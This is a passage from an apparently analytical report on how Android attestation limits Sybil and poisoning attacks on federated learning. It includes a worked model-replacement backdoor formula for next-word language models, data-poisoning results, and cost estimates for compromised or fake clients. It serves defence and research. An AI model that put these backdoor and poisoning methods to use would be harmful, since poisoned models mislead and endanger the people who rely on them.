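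Davidson and colleagues also point to a draft protocol for rate-limited tokens, in which the issuer has to learn something about the service that will receive the token. They advise against using it when the checker and issuer are the same company, because that company could find out which services each phone uses. Having separate organisations do the two jobs avoids this, but people then have to trust them not to share records.

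The alternative is a pseudonym that lasts for a fixed period. Android has one called the Unique ID, which the secure hardware calculates as

$$U = \mathrm{HMAC}(T \,\|\, C \,\|\, R,\; K)$$

HMAC is a hash that nobody can calculate without the secret key $K$, which never leaves the secure hardware. $T$ is a counter that goes up every 30 days, $C$ identifies the app, and $R$ is 1 or 0 depending on whether the phone reports a reset since the ID last changed. The phone keeps the first 128 bits of the hash as the ID. Within a 30-day period, the server receives the same ID each time a phone returns, so it can enforce a limit. Since $R$ has only two possible values, resetting the phone repeatedly yields at most two IDs per period. The server can use the ID to link a phone's visits within a period, but not across periods. According to the Android Open Source Project, only system apps can request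 the ID, so a keyboard that people install themselves could not use it.

A defence against poisoning doesn't need a pseudonym that lasts thirty days. A Sybil attack depends on the attacker's share of each round, so a pseudonym that lasted for one round would be enough to stop a phone from taking two places. Direct anonymous attestation can provide this. The phone calculates $J = H(b)^f$, where $f$ is its secret, $b$ is a label agreed with the server, and $H$ turns the label into an element of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly recover $f$ from $J$. If $b$ is the round number, a phone that checks in twice for the same round produces the same $J$, so the server can detect the repeat, but the phone's values for different rounds look unrelated.

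The server gives up control over how often a phone returns, though random selection partly makes up for this. If the server picks 300 phones from 30,000 in each round, a phone that checked in for all 3,000 rounds of a training run would be selected about 30 times on average.

Rough counts can help to detect abuse without identifying a phone. Certificates from remote key provisioning can include the approximate number of certificates that Google has issued to the phone in the past 30 days, and the Android Open Source Project suggests treating a figure orders of magnitude above average as a possible sign of abuse. This would expose a phone that was collecting certificates for other clients to use. Hoarding may also show up if phones all over the world collect tokens that then arrive from one data centre. But the server can detect this only if it knows where clients connect from, which a relay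 would hide.

### What Google has said about its own system

Bonawitz and colleagues don't explain how their system checked phones while keeping them anonymous. They don't mention batch keys, blind tokens or pseudonyms, and they don't say whether the server limited contributions from each phone.

Bonawitz and colleagues cite Google's SafetyNet service, and nothing in its sample response identifies the phone. If the training server saw only the fields in that sample, it could not have used them to link a phone's visits or to count phones. One genuine phone could have obtained many valid verdicts, unless Google limited requests elsewhere. Google could also have matched verdicts to check-ins by their nonces, and Bonawitz and colleagues don't say whether it kept the two sets of records separate.

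A developer who wanted a documented guarantee could put Privacy Pass in front of the training server. Celi and colleagues leave the attestation method open, so the checker could accept Android key attestation, App Attest or a Play Integrity verdict. The developer would still have to find an organisation to run the checker and decide how many tokens a phone may have.

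## Which compromised phones does attestation reject, and which does it admit?

Attestation rejects most clients that aren't running on a genuine phone, and most phones that started with altered system software. It admits phones whose manufacturer signed the malicious code, phones that an attacker broke into after startup, and clients that hold somebody else's key or proof. The table assumes that the training server requires Android clients to have device integrity and a recognised app.

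| Hostile client | What the server learns | What the server does |
|---|---|---|
| Script or emulator | The evidence doesn't lead back to Google's root. | Refuses it. |
| Modified app on a genuine phone | Google Play doesn't recognise the app. | Refuses it. |
| Phone with an unlocked bootloader | The phone has basic integrity at most. | Refuses it. |
| Uncertified device | The device lacks device integrity. | Refuses it. |
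| Certified phone with infected firmware that its maker signed | Everything looks normal. | Admits it until Google or the server blocks the model or software version. |
| Certified phone that an attacker exploited after it started | Everything looks normal, though the patches may be old. | Admits it. |
| Client with a leaked attestation key | The evidence describes a phone that doesn't exist. | Admits it until Google revokes the key. |
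| Client with another phone's proof | The evidence is true of the other phone. | Admits it, unless the other phone has reached a limit. |

### Scripts, emulators and modified apps

One forged message is enough to fool a server that does not verify what its clients report. Kaspersky's *Divide and conquer* describes how the security company's researchers did this while studying Keenadu, malware that mainly targets Android tablets. They sent the criminals' server a request that imitated one from an infected device. The server sent nothing back at first, because it withheld the malicious code until a device had been infected for two and a half months. The researchers then put an earlier date in the request and received the code.

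A training server that requires key attestation is much harder to fool. An emulator can produce a certificate in the right format, but the signatures won't lead back to Google's root. Google also tells developers to check that the certificate's security level shows the attestation came from a trusted execution environment or a StrongBox chip. Play Integrity does have a label for one kind of virtual device, genuine copies of Google Play Games for PC, which runs Android games on a computer. A server meant to train on phones has no reason to accept this label.

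Criminals often spread malware through modified copies of popular apps. Kaspersky found that a modified WhatsApp from 2022 contained code from two malware families, Triada and BADBOX. Someone who modified a keyboard app in the same way would have to sign it with a new certificate, because only the developer has the original signing key. On a phone with intact system software, the server would receive the wrong certificate fingerprint and Google Play would not recognise the app.

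A recognised app can still be harmful. Kaspersky also found malware in smart-camera apps on Google Play that had more than 300,000 downloads between them. Until Google removed them, the apps would presumably have received a positive app verdict, because Google Play had distributed them. If malicious code got into the official version of a keyboard app, every copy would also pass.

The phone may also have a malicious app unrelated to the keyboard. The default verdicts don't cover other apps, and usually don't need to, because Android normally stops one app from reading another's data. Developers who want a stricter check can also have Play Integrity return the status of Play Protect, Google's malware scanner.

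### Phones with altered system software

A phone with an unlocked bootloader normally fails Play Integrity's device integrity check, but there are exceptions. On Android 12 and earlier, Play Integrity still relies partly on information reported by software, which a rooted phone can falsify. The GrapheneOS project, which develops an Android-based operating system, says that some low-quality phones shipped with broken hardware attestation and still pass Play Integrity. The project has an interest in criticising Play Integrity, since apps that use it often exclude GrapheneOS users, but the claim is consistent with Google's statement that Play Integrity can fall back on other signals when hardware-backed ones are unavailable.

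Some phones let their owner install a different operating system and then lock the bootloader again. The attestation certificate then marks the system as self-signed and includes a fingerprint of the key that signed it. GrapheneOS publishes its fingerprints so that developers can accept phones that run it. A server that accepted self-signed systems without checking their fingerprints would also admit an attacker's system.

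The owner may also be the victim. Kaspersky's *Triada strikes back* describes counterfeit versions of popular phones, sold online in 2025 with the Triada malware already in their system software. Triada loads itself into every app, and its operators have used it to take over messaging accounts and redirect cryptocurrency payments. Kaspersky counted more than 4,500 infected devices and thought the true number could be much higher.

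In every known case, the code identifying the phone's software version differed from the official one in its last letter. This suggests that the counterfeiters had altered the software and could not sign it with the manufacturer's key. If so, verified boot should have exposed the change, and a training server should refuse these phones. Kaspersky doesn't report whether the software carried a valid signature.

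### BADBOX 2.0 and uncertified devices

BADBOX 2.0 is much larger than the other cases and consists of devices that Google never certified. HUMAN Security (2025), a company that tracks online fraud, uncovered it with Google and others and reported more than 1 million infected devices in March 2025. By July, Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) put the number at over 10 million. (A botnet is a network of infected devices under one operator's control.) Many are television boxes, but the FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025) also lists projectors, digital picture frames and car entertainment systems. Some were sold with the malware, and others got it from apps that the buyer had to download during set-up.

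These devices should fail attestation. Anyone can build a device with Android's open-source software, but only certified devices may include Google's apps, according to Google's *Check & fix Play Protect certification status*. Play Integrity doesn't work without the Google Play Store, and device integrity requires a certified manufacturer's system. A server that uses key attestation can require Google's root, which is meant for devices that have passed the tests for Google's apps. This conclusion is based on Google's rules, not on a test of infected devices.

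Rejecting BADBOX 2.0 devices would make a big difference because there are so many. If 10 million of them had been able to join Google's 2019 training system, which served about 10 million phones a day, they would have filled about half the places in each round. An attacker could have filled a quarter of the places by adding about 3.3 million devices, rather than 250 million, because only devices that check in can be given a place.

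The attacker might not have to build the botnet. The FBI says criminals sell or give away access to the home networks of BADBOX 2.0's victims. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a site that investigates cybercrime, looked into a claim that the operators of another botnet, Kimwolf, had hacked into BADBOX 2.0. It was sceptical until it traced an email address in the hackers' screenshot to companies linked to BADBOX 2.0.

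A device that fails attestation can still help an attacker, who can route other computers' traffic through its home internet connection. If the scripts in a hoarding attack connected through infected television boxes, their tokens would seem to come from ordinary homes rather than a single data centre.

### Infected firmware with a valid signature

Keenadu is a harder case, because it was already in the firmware (the system software that a manufacturer supplies) when the manufacturer signed it. Kaspersky examined firmware published by the tablet maker Alldocube and found Keenadu in several versions. All the images it analysed carried valid digital signatures, which an attacker who had only broken into the update server could not have produced. Kaspersky therefore thinks it highly probable that somebody inserted the malware at the build stage. The malicious library was in the firmware's source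 code, named to look like a component from the chip maker MediaTek. Kaspersky believes the manufacturers may not have known about it.

Verified boot confirms who signed the software, but not whether the signer knew what was in it. If verified boot relies on the signatures that Kaspersky found, as seems likely, an infected tablet starts normally, and its secure hardware correctly reports a locked bootloader and a verified system.

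The app verdict doesn't help either, because Keenadu loads into every app as it starts, without changing the copy that Google Play installed. One module copied what people typed into Chrome's address bar and could send their searches to a different search engine. Malware with the same access to a keyboard app could add sentences to the example store, or replace the update before the app hashed it. Kaspersky found the operators using Keenadu mostly for advertising fraud and doesn't mention federated learning.

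An infected model would also have to be certified to receive device integrity, and it is unclear how many were. Google's *Play Protect Certified Android devices* says that certified devices must ship without pre-installed malware. When Android Authority's *Multiple brands of Android tablets shipped with built-in malware* (2026) reported on Keenadu, Google responded by advising people to make sure their devices were certified, but didn't say whether any of the infected models were.

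Two details in Kaspersky's report suggest that some infected devices may have been certified. First, Keenadu's main component stays inactive on devices without the Google Play Store or Google Play services, which only certified devices are eligible to include. This is weak evidence, since a manufacturer could install Google's apps without permission. Second, the original firmware for one Alldocube tablet, released in November 2023, was clean, and every later version was infected, so a certification test on the original version would have found nothing wrong.

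The same tablet shows why requiring recent security updates doesn't always help. The tablet was clean until its owners installed an update that contained the malware. A server that required strong integrity would have encouraged them to install that update.

Once somebody has identified infected firmware, a server can refuse phones that run it. With key attestation, the server can compare the hash of the phone's system software with a list of infected versions. With Play Integrity, the server would mostly depend on Google to change the verdict. But this kind of malware can go undetected for a long time. One infected version of Alldocube's firmware dates from August 2023, two and a half years before Kaspersky published its analysis.

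Nobody seems to have a complete list of infected models. *Android devices ship with firmware-level malware* (2026), from the security company Sophos, reports Keenadu on more than 500 devices in 40 countries. They belonged to nearly 50 models, mostly cheap ones, from manufacturers including BLU, Gigaset and Ulefone. Sophos detected no infected Alldocube devices, so a server that relied on its list would have missed the Alldocube tablets Kaspersky studied. Alldocube has since released new firmware, and Kaspersky found no infection in the versions Alldocube sent it to check.

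### Phones compromised after a clean start

A phone that an attacker takes over after it boots still passes attestation, which covers only what Google calls the device's "booted state". The attacker may also be able to falsify the app identity, because the Android system supplies it. The certificate could then contain a true boot state and a false app identity, so checking the boot state first would not reveal the false identity.

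The patch level is more reliable. According to GrapheneOS, even an attacker who gains full control after the phone starts cannot easily falsify it, because the hardware signs it. But it shows only which flaws the manufacturer has fixed, not whether an attacker has exploited another one. The phone that passed had last been updated 14 months earlier, so an attacker could use any suitable flaw that had become public since then.

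Requiring strong integrity would reduce that period to a year. A server that used key attestation directly could require an update from the past three months, but it would then reject more uncompromised phones. Neither rule would stop an attacker who knew of a flaw that the manufacturer had not discovered.

This kind of compromise has become harder to make permanent. According to Kaspersky, earlier versions of Triada exploited flaws in old versions of Android to take control of phones and alter system files. Recent versions of Android prevent even someone with full control from changing the system partition, where these files are stored. An attacker who breaks into a running phone may therefore have to do it again after every restart.

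The same restriction stops owners from removing malware that is already in the system partition. Kaspersky says attackers are exploiting this by putting malware into firmware before devices go on sale. If the manufacturer then signs that firmware, the restriction does a training server more harm than good, because verified boot approves the malware.

### Leaked attestation keys

An attacker with a leaked attestation key doesn't need a phone. They can use the key to sign a description of an imaginary phone with a locked bootloader, recent patches and the official keyboard app, and the signature will chain back to Google's root certificate.

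A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains how attestation keys leak. Manufacturers handle these keys and their certificates in packages called keyboxes. Many phones store their keybox in an encrypted form that only their own secure hardware can open, so a copy is useless elsewhere. Manufacturers also use unencrypted keyboxes for testing. If a manufacturer or supplier leaves one on phones that it sells, someone may be able to copy the key. Google forbids selling phones with unencrypted keyboxes, but it can't fully automate the check and relies partly on manufacturers' assurances and on audits.

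A-SIT Plus argues that leaked keys are of little use for large criminal campaigns. Criminals who spread fake banking apps would need a steady supply of keys that Google had not yet revoked, and infrastructure to connect their victims' phones to those keys. A-SIT Plus thinks phishing is usually cheaper. In its view, leaked keys appeal more to people who have modified their own phones and want to keep using apps that require attestation.

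This argument is less reassuring for federated learning. A Sybil attack has no victims' phones to connect, because the attacker already runs all the clients. The attacker may also need the key for only a few days, so the speed of revocation matters.

Google finds leaked keys by analysing attestations in use, checking social media and other public sites, and receiving reports from security researchers. Revocation usually follows several days after discovery, but may take longer if it would affect many phones or if the affected phones can securely receive new keys. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that keys traded among people who modify phones often last from a few days to a couple of weeks, but warns that these reports are anecdotal. A key that one attacker kept private might last longer, since fewer people could notice it.

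Suppose an attacker starts using a leaked key on Monday, the first day of a five-day training run like Gboard's. Google discovers the leak on Thursday and revokes the key the following Tuesday, several days after the run has ended. Revocation stops new check-ins with the key, but it doesn't remove the attacker's updates from the model. If the project used secure aggregation, the server couldn't identify those updates and subtract them, so the project would have to go back to a version of the model from before the attack.

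A server could look for leaked keys itself by counting how many clients use each one. If about 1,000 phones from a batch normally take part each night, 10,000 fake clients with the same key would raise the count to 11,000. An attacker with several keys could spread the clients among them to make the increase harder to spot. A-SIT Plus also suggests that some services keep their own revocation lists in addition to Google's. A training server with such a list could block a suspicious key without waiting for Google.

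GrapheneOS recommends a different protection called pinning. The server records a key from a phone's secure hardware when the phone first connects, and requires the phone to use that key from then on. An attacker with a leaked attestation key then can't impersonate a phone that is already registered. This suits a bank, which wants to recognise its customers' phones. It is less useful against a Sybil attack, because the attacker can register new imaginary phones. It would also let the training server link each phone's visits.

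### What the 2026 root change did

Remote key provisioning is the longer-term answer to leaks. According to Google, leaks affect only keys that manufacturers install in the factory. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only remote provisioning.

Sources disagree about whether earlier Android versions required remote provisioning. Google announced in 2022 that it would be mandatory from Android 13, but Google's current guidance says that support was optional under Android 15. A-SIT Plus says that Android 15 requires it. Whichever is right, many phones with factory keys will stay in use for years.

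The new root certificate made these phones easier to identify. Google said in 2022 that it would eventually replace its RSA root key with one that uses ECDSA, a signature method with shorter keys. The new root began signing certificates on February 1, 2026. Since April 10, phones with remotely provisioned keys have used only the new root, according to Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*, a guide for organisations that manage Android devices. Phones with factory keys can't switch, so they remain on the old root.

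Even after the change, a leaked factory key works until Google revokes it, because Google tells developers to trust both roots. If they didn't, they would refuse every phone with a factory key. But the server can now tell from the root whether a phone's key could have leaked in this way.

A-SIT Plus says that services with stricter requirements could reasonably insist on remote provisioning. A training server could instead limit phones with factory keys to, say, 20% of the places in a round. An attacker with leaked factory keys could then fill at most that share, however many clients they ran.

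A server without the new root certificate would reject the phones whose keys are least likely to leak. It would still accept phones with factory keys, as well as anyone using a stolen factory key.

### Another phone's proof

An attacker without a leaked key can use one genuine phone to obtain attestations for other clients, as in the broker attack that Apple warns about. The attacker has to control a phone that passes attestation, either by exploiting it after it boots or through malware in its signed firmware. The Triada malware includes a module that relays the attackers' internet traffic through infected phones, but Kaspersky doesn't report anyone relaying attestations.

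The server can't detect a borrowed proof by examining it, because everything in it is true of the phone that produced it. The main defence is to limit how many proofs each phone can obtain, which an anonymous system could enforce with a pseudonym for each round. If the limit is one proof per round, an attacker who wants a hundred places in a round needs at least a hundred phones.

### What share of compromised phones does the check catch?

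None of the companies and researchers named so far gives a figure for the share of compromised phones that attestation rejects. Google's estimates of how its 2025 rules would change verdicts don't measure this. The fall in strong verdicts, for example, includes honest phones that had gone a year without an update.

The share of compromised phones that attestation rejects would be hard to measure, since nobody knows how many compromised phones there are. Kaspersky and Sophos can count only the infections that their own products detect, and the phones that pass attestation may also be the ones that nobody has noticed. In a smaller, easier study, researchers could buy several models with firmware known to be infected, request attestation verdicts on them and publish the results. This would at least show whether devices with Keenadu receive a device integrity verdict.

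Even an accurate catch rate could be misleading. Kaspersky says that 13,715 of its users have encountered Keenadu or one of its modules, some through ordinary apps. If attestation rejected all 10 million devices in BADBOX 2.0 and admitted every device with Keenadu, its catch rate would be about 99.9%, assuming that all 13,715 cases were devices with infected firmware and that no other devices were compromised. But an attacker who knew which devices attestation admitted would choose Keenadu.

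If all 13,715 devices joined 10 million honest ones, the attacker would fill an average of 0.4 of the 300 places in a round. Without attestation, the BADBOX 2.0 devices could have filled about 150.

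## How much damage can compromised phones do, and how much does attestation prevent?

One compromised phone in one round can be enough to plant a backdoor, if the phone can send a forged update and the server takes a plain average of the updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated this with an attack called model replacement. A phone that runs the app's own training code on bad data is much less dangerous. Attestation can therefore reduce the damage by keeping hostile clients out of the round and by making it harder for any that get in to do anything worse than poison their data.

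### Model replacement

If all $K$ phones in a round report the same amount of data and phone $k$ sends the update $u_k$, the server's averaging formula simplifies to

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k$$

The attacker controls phone $K$ and has prepared a complete model $x$ that contains the backdoor. To make $w_{t+1}$ equal to $x$, the attacker would have to send

$$u_K = K(x - w_t) - \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} u_k$$

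The attacker can't see the other phones' updates and so can't calculate the last term. But late in training, when the model already suits most people's data, the honest updates pull in different directions and nearly cancel out. The attacker can ignore them and send $K(x - w_t)$, which is the change from the current model to the backdoored one, multiplied by the number of phones. The server's average is then

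$$w_{t+1} = x + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} u_k$$

The resulting model is the attacker's model plus roughly one ordinary step of honest training. Early in training that step is larger and more likely to disturb the backdoor, so the attack works best when the model has almost finished learning.

Suppose an attacker controls one of the 300 phones in a round and wants to move a parameter from 0.50 to 0.62. The attacker sends an update of $300 \times 0.12 = 36$. If the other 299 updates add up to 0.3, the new value is $0.50 + 36.3/300 = 0.621$. If the attacker had sent 0.12 instead, the new value would have been 0.5014.

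The right multiplier depends on the server's settings. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' formula, it is the total number of clients in the project divided by the server's learning rate, which equals the number of phones in the round for only one learning rate. An attacker who doesn't know these settings can raise the multiplier each round and test whether the backdoor has taken hold. A multiplier that is somewhat too small still gives the attacker good results.

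Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried the attack on two tasks. In the first, 100 simulated clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ten clients in each round. The attacker wanted the classifier to label certain cars, such as those with racing stripes, as birds. In the second, about 83,000 Reddit users stood in for phones and trained a next-word model, with 100 clients in each round. The backdoor was a sentence completion like the one about pasta from Astoria.

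In both tasks, one malicious client taking part in one round raised the model's accuracy on the backdoor inputs to almost 100%, without affecting its accuracy on the main task. Honest updates then gradually erased the backdoor. Even a weak backdoor, which made the model complete "like driving" with "Jeep", kept working for more than 20 rounds.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) agrees that model replacement can be highly effective but considers it less realistic than poisoning the model slowly over many rounds, because replacement assumes a more powerful attacker. The mathematics of replacement is easy, so the attacker's main obstacle is gaining control of the numbers the phone sends, which attestation is meant to prevent.

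### What honest training code prevents

Now suppose the attacker can fill the phone's example store but can't alter the app. The app starts from $w_t$, takes a series of small steps that each reduce the model's error on a batch of examples, and sends the total change. The developer's code sets the size of the steps and the number of passes through the data, and it doesn't multiply the result by 300.

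Even if the phone trained all the way from $w_t$ to $x$, its update would move the shared model only 1/300 of that distance. With one such phone in every round, and no honest phone pulling the model back, it would take about 208 rounds to cover half the distance. Honest phones do pull it back, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that averaging cancels most of the contribution from poisoned data and that the rest soon fades from the model.

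Unmodified training code also limits the kind of update an attacker can produce. In the next-word experiment, the malicious client measured the model's error only on the last word of the chosen sentence. It also used a learning rate of 2 instead of 20 and made ten passes through its data instead of two. These changes helped produce a model close to the current one except for the backdoor. An attacker who can only type sentences into a phone can't make any of these changes.

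An attacker who can only choose what to type into a phone cannot produce every possible update. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of $\max(a, b)$, which returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes, is always 0 or 1. No training example can make it 7, but an attacker who forges the update can put any number in it.

The attacker can still try to gain influence by adding more data. Under Google's 2019 formula, a phone with 100 times as much data as each of the other 299 would get 100/399 of the total weight, or about 25%. Shejwalkar and colleagues treat 100 times the average as a practical maximum, since a phone can process only so much data in one round. On two of their three datasets, poisoning 1% of clients had a negligible effect even when each poisoned client held 1,000 times the usual amount. They recommend capping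 how much data each client can contribute, and an unaltered app could enforce that cap on the phone.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also compared model replacement with data poisoning when the attacker controls several clients and can wait for the server to select them. On the image task, model replacement with 1% of the clients worked as well as data poisoning with 20%. On the next-word task, model replacement needed eight malicious clients out of 80,000 to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor. Data poisoning needed 400 clients to match this according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000, according to its results section.

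An attacker who can't forge updates would therefore need somewhere between 20 and 250 times as many clients. This is a rough estimate of how much honest training code protects against backdoors when the server takes a plain average. The low number for model replacement makes sense because eight clients out of 80,000 would together be selected an average of once in the experiment's 100 rounds, and the attack needs only one selection.

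### What data poisoning can still do

*WW-FL* (Marx, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses cryptography instead of attestation to restrict clients to data poisoning. Each client splits its training data into random-looking shares and sends them to several servers, which train the model together without any one of them being able to read the data. Clients never handle the model, so they can't forge model updates.

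Marx and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients with 200 CIFAR-10 images each, and 100 clients took part in each round. The malicious clients relabelled all their images, and in the strongest attack they chose the label to which a separate model assigned the lowest probability. When 20% of clients did this, the accuracy of ordinary federated learning with a plain average dropped below 30% at times. WW-FL also lost accuracy, but it was never less accurate than ordinary federated learning.

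This comparison doesn't show how much preventing forged updates helps, because the malicious clients in ordinary federated learning also poisoned only their data. WW-FL's advantage may come from training on the pooled data of ten clients at a time. Even without an attack, it reached 85.7% accuracy after 500 rounds, compared with 66.0% for ordinary federated learning. Marx and colleagues cite earlier work for their claim that model poisoning is the stronger attack.

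Their experiment shows that an attacker with a fifth of the clients can ruin a model that the server trains by plain averaging, even if every client runs honest code and no updates are forged. To prevent this, attestation has to keep the attacker's share of clients small as well as ensure that clients run honest code.

### What share could an attacker control?

According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, a realistic attacker can control at most about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. They base these limits on earlier surveys and discussions with experts, not on a count of compromised phones.

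Their argument is mostly about cost. An attacker has to buy phones at about $25 each and root them, pay for access to a botnet, or break into phones through a popular app, and may then need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. People with that much control over so many phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. Keenadu's operators mostly committed advertising fraud.

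Shejwalkar and colleagues then simulated untargeted attacks. The tasks were to recognise handwritten characters (FEMNIST), classify photographs (CIFAR-10) and classify customers by what they had bought (Purchase). The simulations had between 1,000 and 34,000 clients, and the server selected 25 to 50 of them in each round. With a plain average, the model reached the following accuracy:

| Task | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
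|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction. Its results section gives different losses for FEMNIST (about 5 percentage points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning), so it is unclear which attack did more damage on that task. On the other two tasks, model poisoning did more damage with a tenth as many clients.

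Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that federated learning with a plain average is highly robust in practice. They attribute this to random selection, which leaves many rounds without a compromised client. If the attacker controls 0.01% of clients and the server picks 50 per round, a compromised client takes part in about one round in 200.

Compromised phones pose a greater risk when rounds are larger. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that production systems may select up to 5,000 clients in a round, and the chance that a round includes at least one compromised client would then be about 39%. They also say that larger rounds make model poisoning more effective when the server simply averages the clients' updates.

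The study reports the highest accuracy that the model reached at any time during the run, so a run could get a good score even if its final model were useless. In the attack on the plain average, for example, a compromised client multiplies its update by a number as large as $10^{20}$, and according to the study, the model learns nothing more once the server has selected such a client. Peak accuracy may be a fair measure for an attack that engineers would notice at once, because they could go back to an earlier version of the model. It tells us little about backdoors, which the study did not cover.

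The study is also a poor argument for doing without attestation, because its limits on the attacker's share partly depend on attestation. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service is already protected against Sybil attacks. They say that if an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, the provider should "prioritize improving their security attestation protocols instead of deploying FL". They also list SafetyNet among the defences that a botnet operator would have to evade.

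### Newer attacks

In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) dispute the claim that a plain average is enough and try to make model poisoning more practical. Many attacks designed to get past robust averaging rules require the compromised phones to share information and agree on what to send, usually through a central control server that defenders may discover. In XFED, the compromised phones don't communicate with each other.

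Each compromised phone computes an honest update and then shifts it in the reverse direction. It calculates the size of the shift from how much the shared model changed between earlier rounds. For each parameter, it takes the median change and adds four times the typical deviation from that median. It then combines these values into a single distance. The aim is a harmful update that still looks like one an honest phone might send.

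In one simulation of the XFED attack, 10,000 clients trained a model on the Purchase data, and 20% of them were compromised. The attack reduced the model's accuracy from 75.1% to about 4% when updates were simply averaged. Accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points under Multi-Krum, which keeps only updates that are close to many others. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, where all 100 clients took part in every round, XFED defeated five defences with only 5% of the clients compromised.

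The two studies disagree less than they seem to, and both could be right about the shares they tested. The test on handwritten digits varied the attacker's share from 1% to 30%, so even its lowest setting was 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning. Mouri and colleagues also measure accuracy over the last tenth of the run, which would reveal a collapse that the highest accuracy might hide.

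Mouri and colleagues think that malware could give an attacker a significant share of clients. They describe a hypothetical attack on Gboard in which malware waits until the phone joins a training round and then changes the update before the phone sends it. Some such malware would probably get past attestation. But the XFED attack reduces the need for coordination, not the number of phones required. To make up 20% of the clients in a service with 10 million honest phones a day, the attacker would need 2.5 million phones that pass attestation.

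No known malware seems to come close to compromising 20% of clients. Kaspersky reports that 13,715 users encountered Keenadu. If all their devices joined such a service, they would make up 0.14% of its clients, but that is still more than ten times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for model poisoning.

An attacker could control 20% of clients much more easily by using scripts to create fake ones than by compromising phones. Mouri and colleagues also tested two fake-client attacks, MPAF and PoisonedFL. In MPAF, a fake client needs no training data. It calculates the change that would turn the current shared model into a deliberately bad one, then sends a multiple of that change. With 20% fake clients in the Purchase simulation, each attack reduced the accuracy of the plain average by about 72 percentage points, slightly more than XFED did. Fake clients can thus do as much damage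 as compromised phones if the server accepts them, though Mouri and colleagues acknowledge that client verification may stop them.

### How attestation changes the attacker's share

Let $f$ be the share of compromised phones among those that ask to join. Attestation rejects a fraction $d$ of the compromised phones and wrongly rejects a fraction $r$ of the honest ones. Among the phones it admits, the compromised share is

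$$\frac{f(1-d)}{f(1-d) + (1-f)(1-r)}$$

Suppose that 0.1% of phones are compromised ($f$), and that attestation rejects 90% of compromised phones ($d$) and 5% of honest ones ($r$). These values of $d$ and $r$ are assumptions, not measurements. Out of a million phones, 1,000 are compromised and 999,000 are honest. Attestation admits 100 of the compromised phones and 949,050 of the honest ones, so the compromised share falls to about 0.0105%.

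The table applies this to a server that picks 300 phones at random in each round. Throughout, $f$ is 0.1% and, where there is a check, $r$ is 5%.

| Compromised phones rejected | Compromised share of admitted phones | Chance of at least one in a round | Expected places in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.1% | 26% | 300 |
| 50% | 0.053% | 15% | 158 |
| 90% | 0.0105% | 3.1% | 32 |
| 99% | 0.00105% | 0.3% | 3 |

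If attestation rejects 90% of compromised phones, the chance that a given round includes one falls from about 26% to about 3%. Over 1,000 rounds, compromised phones would still be selected about 32 times. Gboard's next-word model took 3,000 rounds to train, and over that many rounds they would be selected about 95 times.

How much attestation helps depends on the attack. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* reported that the success rate of data poisoning is proportional to the attacker's number of clients. If this holds, cutting the attacker's share of clients by about 90% should also cut the success rate by about 90%.

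Model replacement is different because one compromised phone, selected for one round, can be enough. Suppose one attacker controls all the compromised phones, each can send a forged update, and a backdoor lasts for 20 rounds. The final model will contain the backdoor if the server selected at least one of these phones in the last 20 rounds. The chance of this is about 99.8% without attestation, and still about 47% if attestation rejects 90% of compromised phones. To keep the chance of any compromised phone taking part during the 1,000 rounds below 5%, attestation would have to reject about 99.98% of them.

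These calculations assume that the server takes a plain average. Norm clipping, which limits the size of each update, would stop a phone from multiplying its change by 300. The attacker would then need many places instead of one, so reducing the attacker's share of phones would again make a large difference.

Wrongly rejecting honest phones has a smaller effect on security. If attestation rejected half of them instead of 5%, the compromised share would rise from 0.0105% to about 0.02%. But a check that rejected honest phones without catching any compromised ones would increase the attacker's share.

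The assumed rejection rate is also more reliable for ordinary malware than for a determined attacker. If an attacker uses only compromised phones that pass attestation, $d$ is close to zero, and the protection comes from how hard such phones are to obtain.

### What an extra client costs

Attestation makes the biggest difference against fake clients, which otherwise cost the attacker almost nothing. In the earlier example of ten thousand scripts and thirty thousand phones, suppose attestation rejected 99.9% of the scripts and 5% of the honest phones. The average number of scripts in a round of 300 clients would fall from 75 to about 0.1.

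An attacker who can't use scripts has to obtain phones or a working attestation key. If $H$ honest phones check in each day, an attacker who wants a share $s$ of all clients needs $sH/(1-s)$ phones. The table uses Shejwalkar and colleagues' price of $25 per phone and assumes that there are 10 million honest phones and that the server allows each phone only one place in a round.

| Share of clients | Phones needed | Cost of the phones | Expected places in 1,000 rounds of 300 |
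|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | $25,000 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | $250,000 | 300 |
| 1% | 101,000 | $2.5 million | 3,000 |
| 20% | 2.5 million | $62.5 million | 60,000 |

These prices would put off most attackers who need 20% of the clients, but they are less of an obstacle to model replacement. For $25,000, an attacker could expect 30 chances to replace the model during the run, about as many as in the example where attestation rejects 90% of compromised phones.

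A small project gets much less protection because it has fewer honest phones to outnumber the attacker's. If 30,000 honest phones check in, the attacker needs only three phones, costing $75, to get the same 0.01% share and the same 30 places.

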